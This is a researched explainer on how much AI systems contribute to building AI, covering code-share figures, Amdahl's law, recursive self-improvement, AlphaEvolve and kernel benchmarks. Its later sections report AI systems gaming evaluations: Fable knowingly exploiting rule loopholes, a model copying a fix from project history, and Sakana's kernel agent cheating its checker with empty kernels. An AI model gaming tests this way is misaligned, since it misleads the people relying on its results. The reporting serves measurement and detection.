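# How much AI systems contribute to building AI

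## How an AI system is built and what counts as a contribution by AI

AI development is all the work of making an AI model: research, code, data, training runs, evaluation and hardware. For most of the field's history, people drove every step. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft now use existing models for part of the work. An AI agent is a model that uses tools, runs code and takes many steps towards a goal with little prompting. According to the *Technical primer* (November 2026) from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, agents write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose their own ideas, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

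Experts disagree about how much the use of AI in AI research matters. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a workshop on the question in July 2025, and CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (January 2026) describes the two views. Some observers see this use as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. They disagree partly about facts that companies have not published, and partly because people use the same words for quite different claims. Telling those claims apart takes some knowledge of how a model is made.

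### How a model gets made

Most leading AI companies keep their methods private, but Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (June 2026) describes at length how the company's staff built a model of that name. The model reasons through a problem in writing before it answers. It has about a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and uses about 35 billion of them to process each token (a word or a piece of a word).

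Work begins with a research idea, such as a different internal layout or a new source of text. A full training run is too expensive for testing an unproven idea, so Microsoft's researchers train one "ladder" of small models, each larger than the last, with the change and another without it. They fit a curve to the ladder without the change, L = AC^(−α) + E, where C is the computing used, L is the loss (a score of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen), and A, α and E are constants found by the fit. The efficiency gain is the computing the old design would need to match the new design's loss, estimated from the curve, divided by the computing the new design used. A gain of 1.3 means that the old design would need 30% more computing. Most gains are much smaller, but they add up. The software company Arize notes in its guide to the Microsoft report that after four generations the design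 was 69% more efficient than at the start. Researchers propose the changes, choose which ones to test and interpret the curves.

Every such test needs code, and so does every later step. Engineers write the programs that clean the data, launch the experiments and spread one calculation over thousands of chips. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) divides the work of making a model into engineering and research. Engineering means writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing the training. Research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and working out what to try next.

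To prepare the training data, staff gather web pages, books, papers and public code, remove spam and duplicates, and decide how much of each source to use. Microsoft's staff expressed their priorities as a weighted score: 50% for coding, 17.5% each for mathematics and for science and engineering, 10% for general knowledge and 5% for multilingual text. They searched for the mixture of sources that scored highest and ended with one that was 54.6% code. Small training runs can be misleading when staff choose a mixture. For an earlier generation of models, Microsoft's staff compared a mixture heavy in science text with one heavy in code. The science mixture did better on a science test in the small runs and early in the large run, but fell behind partway through the large run's some 20 trillion tokens. The staff's best guess was that two of the science sources were too repetitive for a large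 model to keep learning from them.

AI can help prepare pre-training data even when a company tries to keep AI-written text out of it. Microsoft AI chose to use no such text in pre-training, but its staff used language models to judge the quality of documents and pick which passages to keep. They also used a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba to find documents that repeated one another in different words.

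Pre-training comes next. The model repeatedly predicts the next token of the text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the error, called the loss. Microsoft's run covered 30 trillion tokens on 8,192 of Nvidia's GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. With 134 million tokens per adjustment, it took about 224,000 adjustments. People choose the settings beforehand, but during the run they do little except watch the loss and step in when something breaks. According to Arize, the loss on this run jumped occasionally and recovered each time without anyone's help. A shorter phase, mid-training, then reuses the best of the same text in longer stretches, with more science and mathematics, to prepare the model for the next stage. This preparation can determine whether that stage works at all. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) cites an experiment in which one reinforcement-learning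 recipe produced strong gains on Alibaba's Qwen, whose mid-training was dense in reasoning, but failed entirely on Meta's Llama, which had no such mid-training.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the better ones more likely. Arize reports that Microsoft's model made 128 attempts at a mathematics problem and a program checked the answers. Other models, including one trained on thousands of human preference ratings, graded qualities such as tone, which no program can check. People choose the tasks, write the marking rules, supply the ratings and close loopholes, which takes real effort. For example, when the model was given a bug to fix, it sometimes found the original fix in the project's history, so the engineers rebuilt the practice environments with the history removed.

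Staff evaluate the model throughout this process. Microsoft's team kept nearly 40 internal tests for pre-training alone, because the answers to public tests leak into training text. Later, people compared the model's answers side by side with those of other models, and testers tried to provoke it into unsafe behaviour. Staff decide what to test and whether the results are good enough for a release. Engineers then serve the model, which means running it for users quickly and cheaply, and this need also affects the design. Splitting some layers of the model into 1,024 specialised blocks did better in Microsoft's ladder tests, but the team chose 512 to keep training and serving efficient.

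AI development depends on chips. Engineers at Nvidia design them, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them with ultraviolet-light machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, as the blog post *A Crash Course on AI* explains. Other people build, power and repair the data centres. Epoch AI, a research organisation, divides development into narrower tasks and rates how far AI has taken over each one.

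### Four claims that people run together

People who say that AI is building AI may mean that it does part of the work, that it saves time, that it makes models improve faster, or that each improvement speeds up the next.

In a hypothetical laboratory, engineers need 100 days to develop a new training method, and the models gain ten points a year on a combined test score. An AI agent starts to write nearly all of the engineers' code, but they spend as long checking it as they used to spend writing it. AI now does a large share of the work but saves no time. A better agent needs less checking, so the engineers finish in 60 days. Their method still has to wait until day 100 for chips, so the models still gain ten points a year. The engineers then use the 40 spare days to find better methods to run in the same chip time. This raises the models' gain to fifteen points a year, so AI has now sped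 up their improvement. But if the new models help the engineers no more than the old ones did, the improvement doesn't compound and the rate stays at fifteen points a year.

Real companies have gaps similar to those in this example. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, by Sarma, Steratore and colleagues at the policy institute RAND (2026), finds that AI generates most new code at several leading laboratories, but that it remains unclear how much this speeds up research. No company systematically reports how much of a model's improvement comes from ideas that AI produced.

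The third claim is also harder to establish than it looks, because it is about cause. A company that doubles its stock of chips may see its models improve faster whether or not AI wrote any of its code. Faster-rising test scores therefore can't establish the claim until someone has separated the effect of AI from the effect of spending.

### Amdahl's law

Much of the distance between the second claim and the third comes down to arithmetic. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a process speeds up the whole only as far as the remaining parts allow. Programmers write his law as

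speed-up of the whole = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the original time that the faster part took and s is how many times faster that part now runs. Suppose AI speeds up 80% of a project's time tenfold. The untouched 20% still takes 0.2 of the original schedule and the rest shrinks from 0.8 to 0.08. The whole project now takes 0.28 of the time it did, which makes it about 3.6 times faster. If s grows without limit, the term p/s vanishes and leaves 1/0.2, so no speed-up of that part can take the whole past 5. The untouched work also looms larger than before. It was a fifth of the old schedule, and after the tenfold speed-up it fills 71% of the new one.

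In this law, p is a share of time, but it is easy to confuse with the share of output that companies often publish, such as the fraction of code that AI wrote. If AI writes 80% of the lines but writing code took only 30% of the engineers' week before AI, p is at most 0.3. Even if writing code became instantaneous, the week's work would go only about 1.4 times faster.

The formula also assumes that the job stays the same, but in practice it changes. In April 2026 Anthropic's model Claude made more than 800 fixes to a class of errors, work that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. Anthropic gives this as an example of work that would not have happened otherwise, so although the fixes may be valuable, they did not shorten anyone's schedule by four years. The slow part of a job can also become faster. Human review of code became a bottleneck at Anthropic as the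 volume of code grew, and the company now has Claude also examine each proposed change before it is merged. Running experiments still takes computing power, however quickly an agent can write them.

### Self-bootstrapping and recursive self-improvement

Two terms describe the fourth claim. Self-bootstrapping means that AI helps build a successor that is better at helping build the next one. Recursive self-improvement is the extreme case, in which an AI system autonomously designs and develops its own successor. Anthropic and the AI Security Institute both use the second term in roughly this strict sense. Sarma and colleagues found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors, so recursive self-improvement in this sense is not publicly known to have happened.

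Many people use the term more loosely. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) applies it even to cases where the gains quickly die out. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) finds the related word "self-improvement" used for everything from a model revising its own answer to systems that conduct AI research. Researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and other Chinese institutions use a stricter definition, according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (September 2026). They require an improvement to last beyond a single task and pass to the successor, which rules out a chatbot that corrects one reply. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, points out in ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that, on the loosest definition, this has been happening for years, since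 developers have long used one generation of models to write code for the next.

*Iron Makes Iron* (2026), written by an OpenAI employee in a personal capacity, proposes names for the two ends of this range. In weak recursion, a technology is a key input to making more and better versions of itself, as iron was for smiths and software is for programmers. In strong recursion, a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor on its own, which as far as anyone knows has never happened. The distinction is a good one, though self-bootstrapping falls somewhere in between, because people stay in charge but the new version has to be better at helping them than the old one.

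A compiler is a program that translates the code people write into instructions that a chip can run. Many compilers can translate their own source code, so programmers use the existing version to build the next, a practice they have called bootstrapping for decades. Rebuilding itself does not make a compiler more capable, because any new ability comes from a programmer who wrote it into the source. In the standard build of GCC, a widely used free compiler, the new compiler compiles its own source code, the result compiles the same source again, and the build fails if the two outputs differ. A better optimiser in the source can make the rebuilt compiler run faster, but compiling the same source again brings no further gain. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose 2001 work popularised the term recursive self-improvement, meant something more than this. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models*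 (2026) summarises his view as requiring a system to expand its capacity to improve, beyond getting better at its tasks.

Yudkowsky was extending an older argument. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines" (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, doubt that this is certain. Good assumes that gains will compound once AI does all of the work, but a laboratory with no human staff could still slow down if good ideas became harder to find faster than its models became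 better at finding them, or if it ran short of chips or data.

For decades, the argument applied to no existing machine. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber gave it a mathematical form in his Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile, but the machine remained theoretical. In practice, according to Anthropic's timeline, the company's staff wrote their own code until 2023 and then began copying short snippets from chatbots. In February 2025, Anthropic released a research preview of Claude Code, an agent that could write and edit files and run the code itself. By mid-2026, such agents were delegating hours of work to other agents.

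## How much of the code AI systems write

Before Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, Claude wrote a low-single-digit percentage of the code that the company's engineers merged into their shared codebase. By May 2026, it wrote more than 80%. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, Anthropic told investors in filings before its public share offering that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026. The company also said that each engineer contributed, on average, more than 45 times as much code per day from July through September 2026 as in 2024.

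Google put the AI-generated share of its new code at 25% in October 2024, 50% in the autumn of 2025 and 75% in April 2026. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* reports that Google's engineers review what the AI generates. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* still cited the April figure in late October 2026. The figure covers the whole company, and most of Google's engineers do not work on AI models, so the share for the code behind Gemini, its main family of models, could be higher or lower.

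Other developers have published less. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in April 2025 that AI wrote 20% to 30% of the code in some projects, according to Jacobs in *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*. Meta's internal documents set a target for some teams in the first half of 2026, which was for 65% of their engineers to use AI to write more than 75% of the code they commit. If every engineer on a team commits the same amount, the team could meet this target with AI writing only about 49% of its code (0.65 × 0.75).

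OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the company's own use of agents but doesn't give the share of its code that AI wrote. It says that data on the amount of code is easy to gather but hard to interpret, because nobody knows how closely that amount tracks research progress. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found from usage records that nearly everyone at OpenAI uses its coding agent, Codex. The code shipped per active contributor has also risen several-fold since before 2025, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. Neither finding shows what share of the code AI wrote.

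| Company | Date | Share by AI | Share of what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Before February 2025 | Low single digits | Merged code | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | Over 80% | Lines merged to production | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 90% | "Contributions" to the codebase | Business Standard |
| Google | October 2024 | 25% | New code | The Decoder |
| Google | Autumn 2025 | 50% | New code | The Decoder |
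| Google | April 2026 | 75% | New code | The Decoder |
| Microsoft | April 2025 | 20–30% | Code in some projects | Jacobs |

### What counts as a line written by AI

Software teams keep their code in a shared repository, which records which engineer or agent submitted each change. But an engineer can submit code that a model wrote, so a company needs a second record to calculate the share of its code that AI wrote. This could be a log of the AI suggestions that engineers accepted or a label that an agent attaches to its own changes. Both can miss code that an engineer pastes in from a chat window.

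Anthropic acknowledges unspecified gaps in its attribution system. It also notes that the lines it does not credit to Claude include auto-generated code, such as the output of ordinary conversion programs, which no person typed either. Both problems lower the reported share. Other choices can raise it substantially. Suppose a team merges 1,000 lines in one week, of which an agent wrote 600, an engineer typed 200 and a conversion program generated 200. The agent also wrote 1,500 lines of scripts that the team ran once and deleted. The AI share is 60% of the merged lines, 75% if the team leaves out the generated ones, and 91% if it then adds the scripts.

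Anthropic's September figure is hard to place on this scale. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the company did not define a "contribution", which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. Anthropic also did not explain how much of Claude's code reaches users without a person changing it first. It calculated this and other operating figures in the filing from internal records, and it warned investors that no third party had verified them. Anthropic also sells Claude Code, and a high share helps it advertise the product.

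Nadella's figure has a different denominator. Thubron's *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written* reports it as a share of the code already in Microsoft's repositories, some of which is presumably decades old. AI's share of a whole codebase rises much more slowly than its share of new code, so Microsoft's 20–30% and Google's 50% later that year may be closer than they look.

The percentages also don't show how the tools have changed, because a line counts the same whether it came from autocomplete or an agent. An autocomplete tool suggests the rest of a line or function as the engineer types, and the engineer accepts or rejects each suggestion. An agent takes a whole task and returns a finished change, sometimes across many files. Autocomplete was the usual tool at the time of Google's first figure, and by April 2026 its engineers were handing whole tasks to agents. Google's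 share tripled, but its engineers' daily work may have changed more than that increase suggests.

Company policy can also affect how much of the code AI writes. Jacobs reports that Google has in some cases tied the use of AI tools to performance reviews. An engineer whose review depends on using AI has a reason to ask it for a small fix even when typing the fix would be quicker. Anthropic says it does not reward people for the number of lines they produce.

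### Amodei's forecast of 90%

In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and that it might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. Six months later he said Claude was writing "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's own code. He then told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, in an interview that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it works with, and news articles reported this answer. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei replied that it held on many teams but "not uniformly".

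*Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, published by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research about seven months after the forecast, disputes the claim. Redwood estimated that AI wrote roughly 50% of merged lines across Anthropic and 90% on a minority of teams. The 50% figure is an informed guess based on public statements and private conversations with Anthropic employees. Redwood accepted that the share would be closer to 90% if one counted any code that was at all useful, including scripts that ran once, but thought few listeners would take Amodei to mean that.

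Anthropic later made much the same distinction in a footnote to its June 2026 essay. Its leaders' public estimates of 90% or more include scripts and experimental code, while the figure of over 80% covers only lines merged to production. The footnote supports Redwood's view that the two sides were counting different things, though it doesn't confirm Redwood's 50% figure. The looser count is still in use. Thubron reports that at about the time of the official 80% figure, Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, said on a podcast that Claude wrote "90%-plus" of the company's code.

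Redwood expected a reasonable version of the forecast to come true nine to fifteen months after Amodei made it, between December 2025 and June 2026. Fourteen months after the forecast, Anthropic's stricter count was over 80%, though it leaves out some of the lines Claude wrote. After eighteen months, the company reported over 90% but did not say how it counted. Amodei was right about the direction at Anthropic, but too early by perhaps most of a year.

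Redwood called it charitable to apply the forecast to Anthropic alone, and the forecast was much further off for programmers in general. The software company Sonar surveyed 1,149 technology professionals who wrote code or managed people who did. According to EconoTimes, respondents estimated that AI generated or significantly assisted an average of 42% of the code they committed or contributed in 2025. That figure overstates how much code AI wrote, since it includes code that AI only assisted with.

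### Why a code share does not measure replaced labour

"AI writes 80% of the code" does not mean that AI does 80% of what programmers used to do, because engineers now merge far more code than before. In Anthropic's figures, merged lines per engineer were flat for four years before the eightfold rise mentioned earlier began in 2025.

If an engineer now merges eight times as many lines of code as in 2024, and Anthropic attributes 80% of them to Claude, the remaining 20% would be 1.6 times (0.2 × 8) everything an engineer merged in 2024, when people wrote nearly all of the code.

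Engineers at Anthropic are probably not typing 60% more than they did, since the company says they now spend much of their time directing and reviewing. More likely, the remainder contains a lot of auto-generated code, along with lines by Claude that the attribution system missed. The 1.6 figure is also an upper limit, because Claude's share is "over" 80%. The September figures imply an even larger remainder. If Claude wrote 90% of 45 units, the other 10% is 4.5 units, and it is very hard to believe that people typed all of that.

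A high AI share can also come entirely from additional code. If engineers typed as much as they did in 2024 and Claude added everything else, Claude's share would be 7/8, or 87.5%, at eight times the 2024 output, and 44/45, or about 98%, at 45 times. AI would then write nearly all of the code without having replaced any of what people used to write. But a 90% share could equally mean that output stayed flat and AI replaced nine-tenths of the typing. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing how total output changed and what the additional code is for.

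Redwood Research argues that much of the code AI systems write may be worth little, because AI makes low-value code so easy to produce. A reader replied that good companies review code before they merge it, so a large amount of poor code would mean that their standards had collapsed. But code can be correct and still not matter much. AI might write a web page for browsing an experiment's results that nobody would have built by hand, and each line of it would count as much as a line that fixes the training program.

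Anthropic gives two different baselines for the eightfold rise, 2024 in one place and 2021–2025 in another. The rise from eight times to 45 times would mean that output per engineer grew more than fivefold between one quarter and the next. Some of that growth may reflect a difference in counting, since the earlier figure covers merged lines and the later one covers code "contributed".

The volume of code has also grown outside Anthropic. GitHub, which hosts most of the world's software projects, received roughly a billion commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025. By mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week, a rate of about 14 billion a year.

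### Quality and review

More code helps only if it works. To measure this, Anthropic has a separate copy of Claude read the record of each Claude Code session and judge whether the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the success rate rose from about 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026.

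In one such session, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little more than some text about the problem. Claude changed one setting at a time until it found the debugging option that caused the crashes, then reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally take two to three days.

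The trend in this rate is more trustworthy than its level. A Claude judge may miss the same errors as the Claude agent it judges, and the rate also changes when engineers hand over different work. OpenAI's results vary widely by type of task. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

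Code also has to be clear enough for the next engineer to build on. Many of Anthropic's staff, though not all, think that Claude's code was harder to build on than human code in late 2025 and roughly equal to it by mid-2026. These are the opinions of people who work for the company that makes Claude. A better test would have engineers maintain both kinds of code for a year without knowing which was which.

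Reviewers are under more strain than writers. Suppose an engineer in 2024 spent half a day each week reading colleagues' changes. Reading eight times as much code with the same care would take four days a week, and reading 45 times as much would take more than 22 days. Some of the new code is surely easy to check, and nobody needs to read generated files line by line. But if the September figure is roughly right, people at Anthropic can't be reading most of the code as closely as they once did.

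Anthropic's answer is the automated reviewer described earlier, which it tested on past changes to its code. The reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, the company's public chat service, before they reached users. Anthropic's own engineers had written that code and missed those bugs, so catching a third is a real gain. Anthropic did not publish the number of false alarms, each of which an engineer has to look into.

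An automated reviewer may do worse on Claude's own code than on code written by people. Two engineers tend to make different mistakes, but a model that reviews its own change can repeat the misunderstanding it had when writing it. Anthropic's test on past incidents can't measure this because people wrote the code.

### Coding tools that help build themselves

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for its Codex agent. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) describes it as the company's first model that was "instrumental in creating itself". OpenAI's Codex team used early versions of the model to debug its training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results, according to APH Networks' *OpenAI's Newest GPT Model Helped to Build Itself*, a repost of a PC Mag article. The article adds that the model suggested improvements throughout but was not the main tool in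 its own development.

Some headlines turned this into the claim that Codex had built itself. Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) calls that an overstatement and notes that other software companies already use AI for similar jobs. It does seem to be an overstatement, since none of the tasks OpenAI listed involves deciding what the model should be or how to train it. They are support work that takes up much of an engineer's week, so the help may have been considerable, but OpenAI gave no measurement and said only that the team was "blown away" by it. Werth's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that helped build itself* notes that Anthropic had recently made a similar claim about Claude Cowork, one of its own agents.

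These claims can blur the two parts of an agent such as Codex, the trained model and the ordinary program around it that opens files, runs commands and passes the results back to the model. When the agent rewrites that program, the tool may become faster or more convenient, but the model's parameters don't change. In this respect the agent resembles a compiler that translates its own source code. Debugging a training run is closer to self-bootstrapping, because it helps produce a new model.

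OpenAI publishes the code of the surrounding program, so outsiders can study how its engineers' output has changed. Epoch AI examined 7,524 changes merged into the public Codex repository between April 2025 and June 2026. It asked three AI models how long one experienced engineer without AI would have needed for each change, and took the middle estimate. Epoch then divided those hours evenly over the days the author worked on the change and added up each day's total for 41 core contributors.

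The share of those working days that contained at least 24 hours' worth of estimated work, which no one could have done by hand, rose from 0.7% in the third quarter of 2025 to 8.2% in the second quarter of 2026. The share with at least 12 hours' worth rose from 7.1% to 25.1% over the same period. The comparison starts in the third quarter of 2025 because that quarter has data for 422 days. The 24-hour figure for the quarter before was 2.0%, but it is based on only 101 days. About three-quarters of days in the latest quarter fell below 12 hours, although the contributors may also have done work that never reached this repository.

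These three estimates are rough. On a typical change, the highest was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch treats the results as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently. Epoch also didn't try to identify which lines Codex had written, so the study doesn't give the share of code written by AI, even though the tool's code is public.

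## Kernels, compilers and faster training code

The number of lines of code that AI writes shows little about their value, but engineers can time how fast some kinds of code run. A kernel is a small program that runs one heavy computation, such as matrix multiplication, on an AI chip. Training uses a small set of kernels over and over. In Microsoft's run, each of the roughly 224,000 adjustments to the model needed the same operations in every layer. If an AI system makes one of those kernels faster, the run ends sooner, or the company does more training on the same chips. The next model benefits directly, whether or not the faster kernel saves engineers any time.

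### How AlphaEvolve searches for better programs

Google DeepMind announced an agent called AlphaEvolve in May 2025. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) explain how it works in *AlphaEvolve*. An engineer marks the parts of a program that AlphaEvolve may change and writes an evaluation function, which runs any version of the program and returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve picks an earlier version from its database and puts it in a prompt, along with other good versions and their scores. A language model proposes a change, the evaluation function scores the changed program, and AlphaEvolve adds the program and its scores to the database, where later rounds can build on it.

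Most of the proposals came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast model, and the larger Gemini 2.0 Pro supplied fewer but better ones. Evaluating a single program can take around 100 hours of computing, so the evaluator can start with less demanding tests and run the rest only on programs that pass. The database keeps varied programs as well as the highest scorers, so that the search doesn't get stuck on small variations of one idea. When Novikov and colleagues gave the model the same starting program every time instead of building on earlier results, the system did worse on both mathematical problems they tried.

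A wrong suggestion wastes only computing time, because the evaluator gives it a low score. But the method works only where a program can score suggestions, and someone has to write that program, which can be slow. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics, describes many months of effort to find the constraints and scoring rules that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

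### What Google gained

A chip's fastest memory can't hold a large matrix, so a matrix multiplication kernel cuts the work into tiles. The best tile size depends on the chip and the shape of the matrices, and Google's engineers had written a rule for choosing it. AlphaEvolve rewrote this rule for an important kernel used to train Gemini, and the evaluator timed each version on Google's AI chips (TPUs). The matrix shapes came from real use. Half of them guided the search, and the other half tested whether the new rule worked on shapes not used in the search. Because the rule only chose the tile size, a bad version could slow the kernel but not make its answers wrong.

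The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. A kernel running at 1.23 times its old speed takes about 81% of its old time (1/1.23), which saves 19%. If that saving is 1% of the whole run, the kernel originally took about 5% of the training time (0.01/0.19), so even an infinitely fast version could have saved only about 5% (Amdahl's law).

A 1% saving is still worthwhile on a run with 8,192 chips, like Microsoft's, because it does about as much as adding 83 chips. Novikov and colleagues also report that the search took days, whereas engineers would have needed several months. Google DeepMind's announcement (2025) put the engineers' time at "weeks", so the labour saving is less certain than the speed-up.

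AlphaEvolve also changed how Google assigns jobs to machines in its data centres. A machine that runs out of memory while half its processor is idle can't accept another job, which wastes the idle half. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for ranking the machines that could take a job. If c is the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m is the share of its free memory, then

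score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and the job goes to the machine with the highest score. The last two terms are smallest when c and m are equal, so the formula favours machines where the job would use up both resources evenly. A job that takes half of each scores −3. A job that takes 90% of the processor and 10% of the memory scores about −10, because it would leave plenty of memory with hardly any processor capacity to go with it.

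Google tested the formula on a simulator and on recent workloads that the search had not used, then installed it across its data centres. In measurements after installation, it recovered an average of 0.7% of the data centres' computing resources. The data centres do much more than train models, so only part of this gain reaches AI development.

Gemini models thus sped up the training of Gemini models, a small case of AI helping to build its successor. Novikov and colleagues call the gains "moderate" and say each round of feedback takes months. Each improvement to the tiling rule also leaves less room to improve it further.

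Google DeepMind's May 2026 update, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), lists further uses. The system found better rules for deciding which data to keep in fast memory, in two days rather than months, and Google now regularly uses it in designing its chips. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. This is far more than the 1% gain for Gemini, perhaps because Klarna's code had more room for improvement. Google DeepMind did not give a newer figure for Gemini's training time.

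*CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source version of AlphaEvolve's method that other groups can use. This version matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

### Anthropic's test on training code

Anthropic gives each model it releases a program that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again, and the result has to pass the same correctness checks each time. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster on average in May 2025. Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

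Anthropic warns against reading this as a real-world training speed-up, because the result depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved. A 52-fold speed-up means that more than 98% of the program's original running time was avoidable. No company would start a large training run with code that wasteful. If a production run already gets 40% of the peak speed out of its chips, a rewrite that does the same arithmetic can make it at most 2.5 times faster.

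The rise from 3 to 52 is better evidence, since the task stayed the same while the models changed. It shows that Claude became much better at this kind of optimisation in under a year. Anthropic calls the latest result superhuman, which seems fair if it refers to how quickly Claude reaches it. But the company did not report how much a skilled person could improve the same code in a week or a month.

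Models gain much less on code that people have already optimised. The LessWrong post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a test in which models could each use 100 million tokens to try to beat the fastest known program for training a small image classifier. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 found no improvement, while Anthropic's Fable cut the training time from 1.98 to 1.828 seconds, or 7.6%. Fable also exploited loopholes in the rules, sometimes knowingly, so people had to regrade much of its work.

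### Kernel benchmarks

KernelBench, a benchmark that researchers at Stanford University released in 2025, tests whether models can write fast kernels from scratch. It has 250 problems: 100 single operations, 100 short chains of operations and 50 whole models. Each problem comes with a version written in PyTorch, a free library popular with AI researchers, and the model being tested has to write a faster one. At launch, the best models matched PyTorch on fewer than 20% of the problems, according to a summary in *AutoSci* (2026).

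Newer models do much better, although how much better depends on the checks. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), from Meta and Stanford, tested seven models in May 2026. GPT-5.5's kernels averaged 1.43 times PyTorch's speed under the usual rules, but only 0.88 times under stricter ones.

The table gives the results under the stricter rules. A speed of 1 matches PyTorch's, and the percentage is the share of problems on which the model's kernel was correct and faster than PyTorch's. Each model had five attempts at each problem, and the fastest correct one counted.

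| Model | Single operations | Chains of operations | Whole models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 (52%) | 0.85 (65%) | 0.92 (32%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.84 (47%) | 0.73 (63%) | 0.86 (38%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.28 (35%) | 0.65 (59%) | 0.76 (26%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.53 (34%) | 0.62 (59%) | 0.63 (24%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.46 (35%) | 0.60 (53%) | 0.80 (28%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.58 (36%) | 0.57 (48%) | 0.77 (30%) |
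| Kimi K2.6 | 0.32 (34%) | 0.62 (55%) | 0.59 (24%) |

These averages understate how useful the kernels are. An engineer can keep the ones that beat PyTorch and discard the rest, losing only the effort of writing and testing them. For that purpose, the share of kernels that beat PyTorch matters more than their average speed. But a faster kernel can still be unusable if it needs more memory than the chip has free, and 28% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels needed more memory than PyTorch did.

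The models in this test also had to write each kernel without running it. An agent that can time its own attempts should do better, and METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, built one. *AI Agents Speed Up GPU Kernels 1.81x with Scaffolding*, a summary of that work, reports an average speed-up of 1.81 times at about $20 per problem, using older models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. METR had first removed 45 poor problems from the benchmark.

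### False speed-ups and how to catch them

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced an "AI CUDA Engineer", named after the system programmers use to write code for Nvidia's chips. Sakana reported kernels 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch's, and Lange and his co-authors at the company described their collection as "A Verified CUDA Kernel Dataset". The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported that some of the kernels were bogus, because the AI had found a way to cheat the evaluation, and that a Twitter user had spotted the problem.

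Sakana then found that the system could exploit other weaknesses in the benchmark. The company apologised in a statement, which the news site Hackster added to its article *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. Sakana said it had closed many of the loopholes and promised to revise its results.

*KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, lists common tricks of this kind. Some kernels do nothing. The test program computes the correct answer first, and if the empty kernel's output happens to occupy the same memory, the checker finds the correct answer there. Other submissions contain a real kernel but call an ordinary library function instead.

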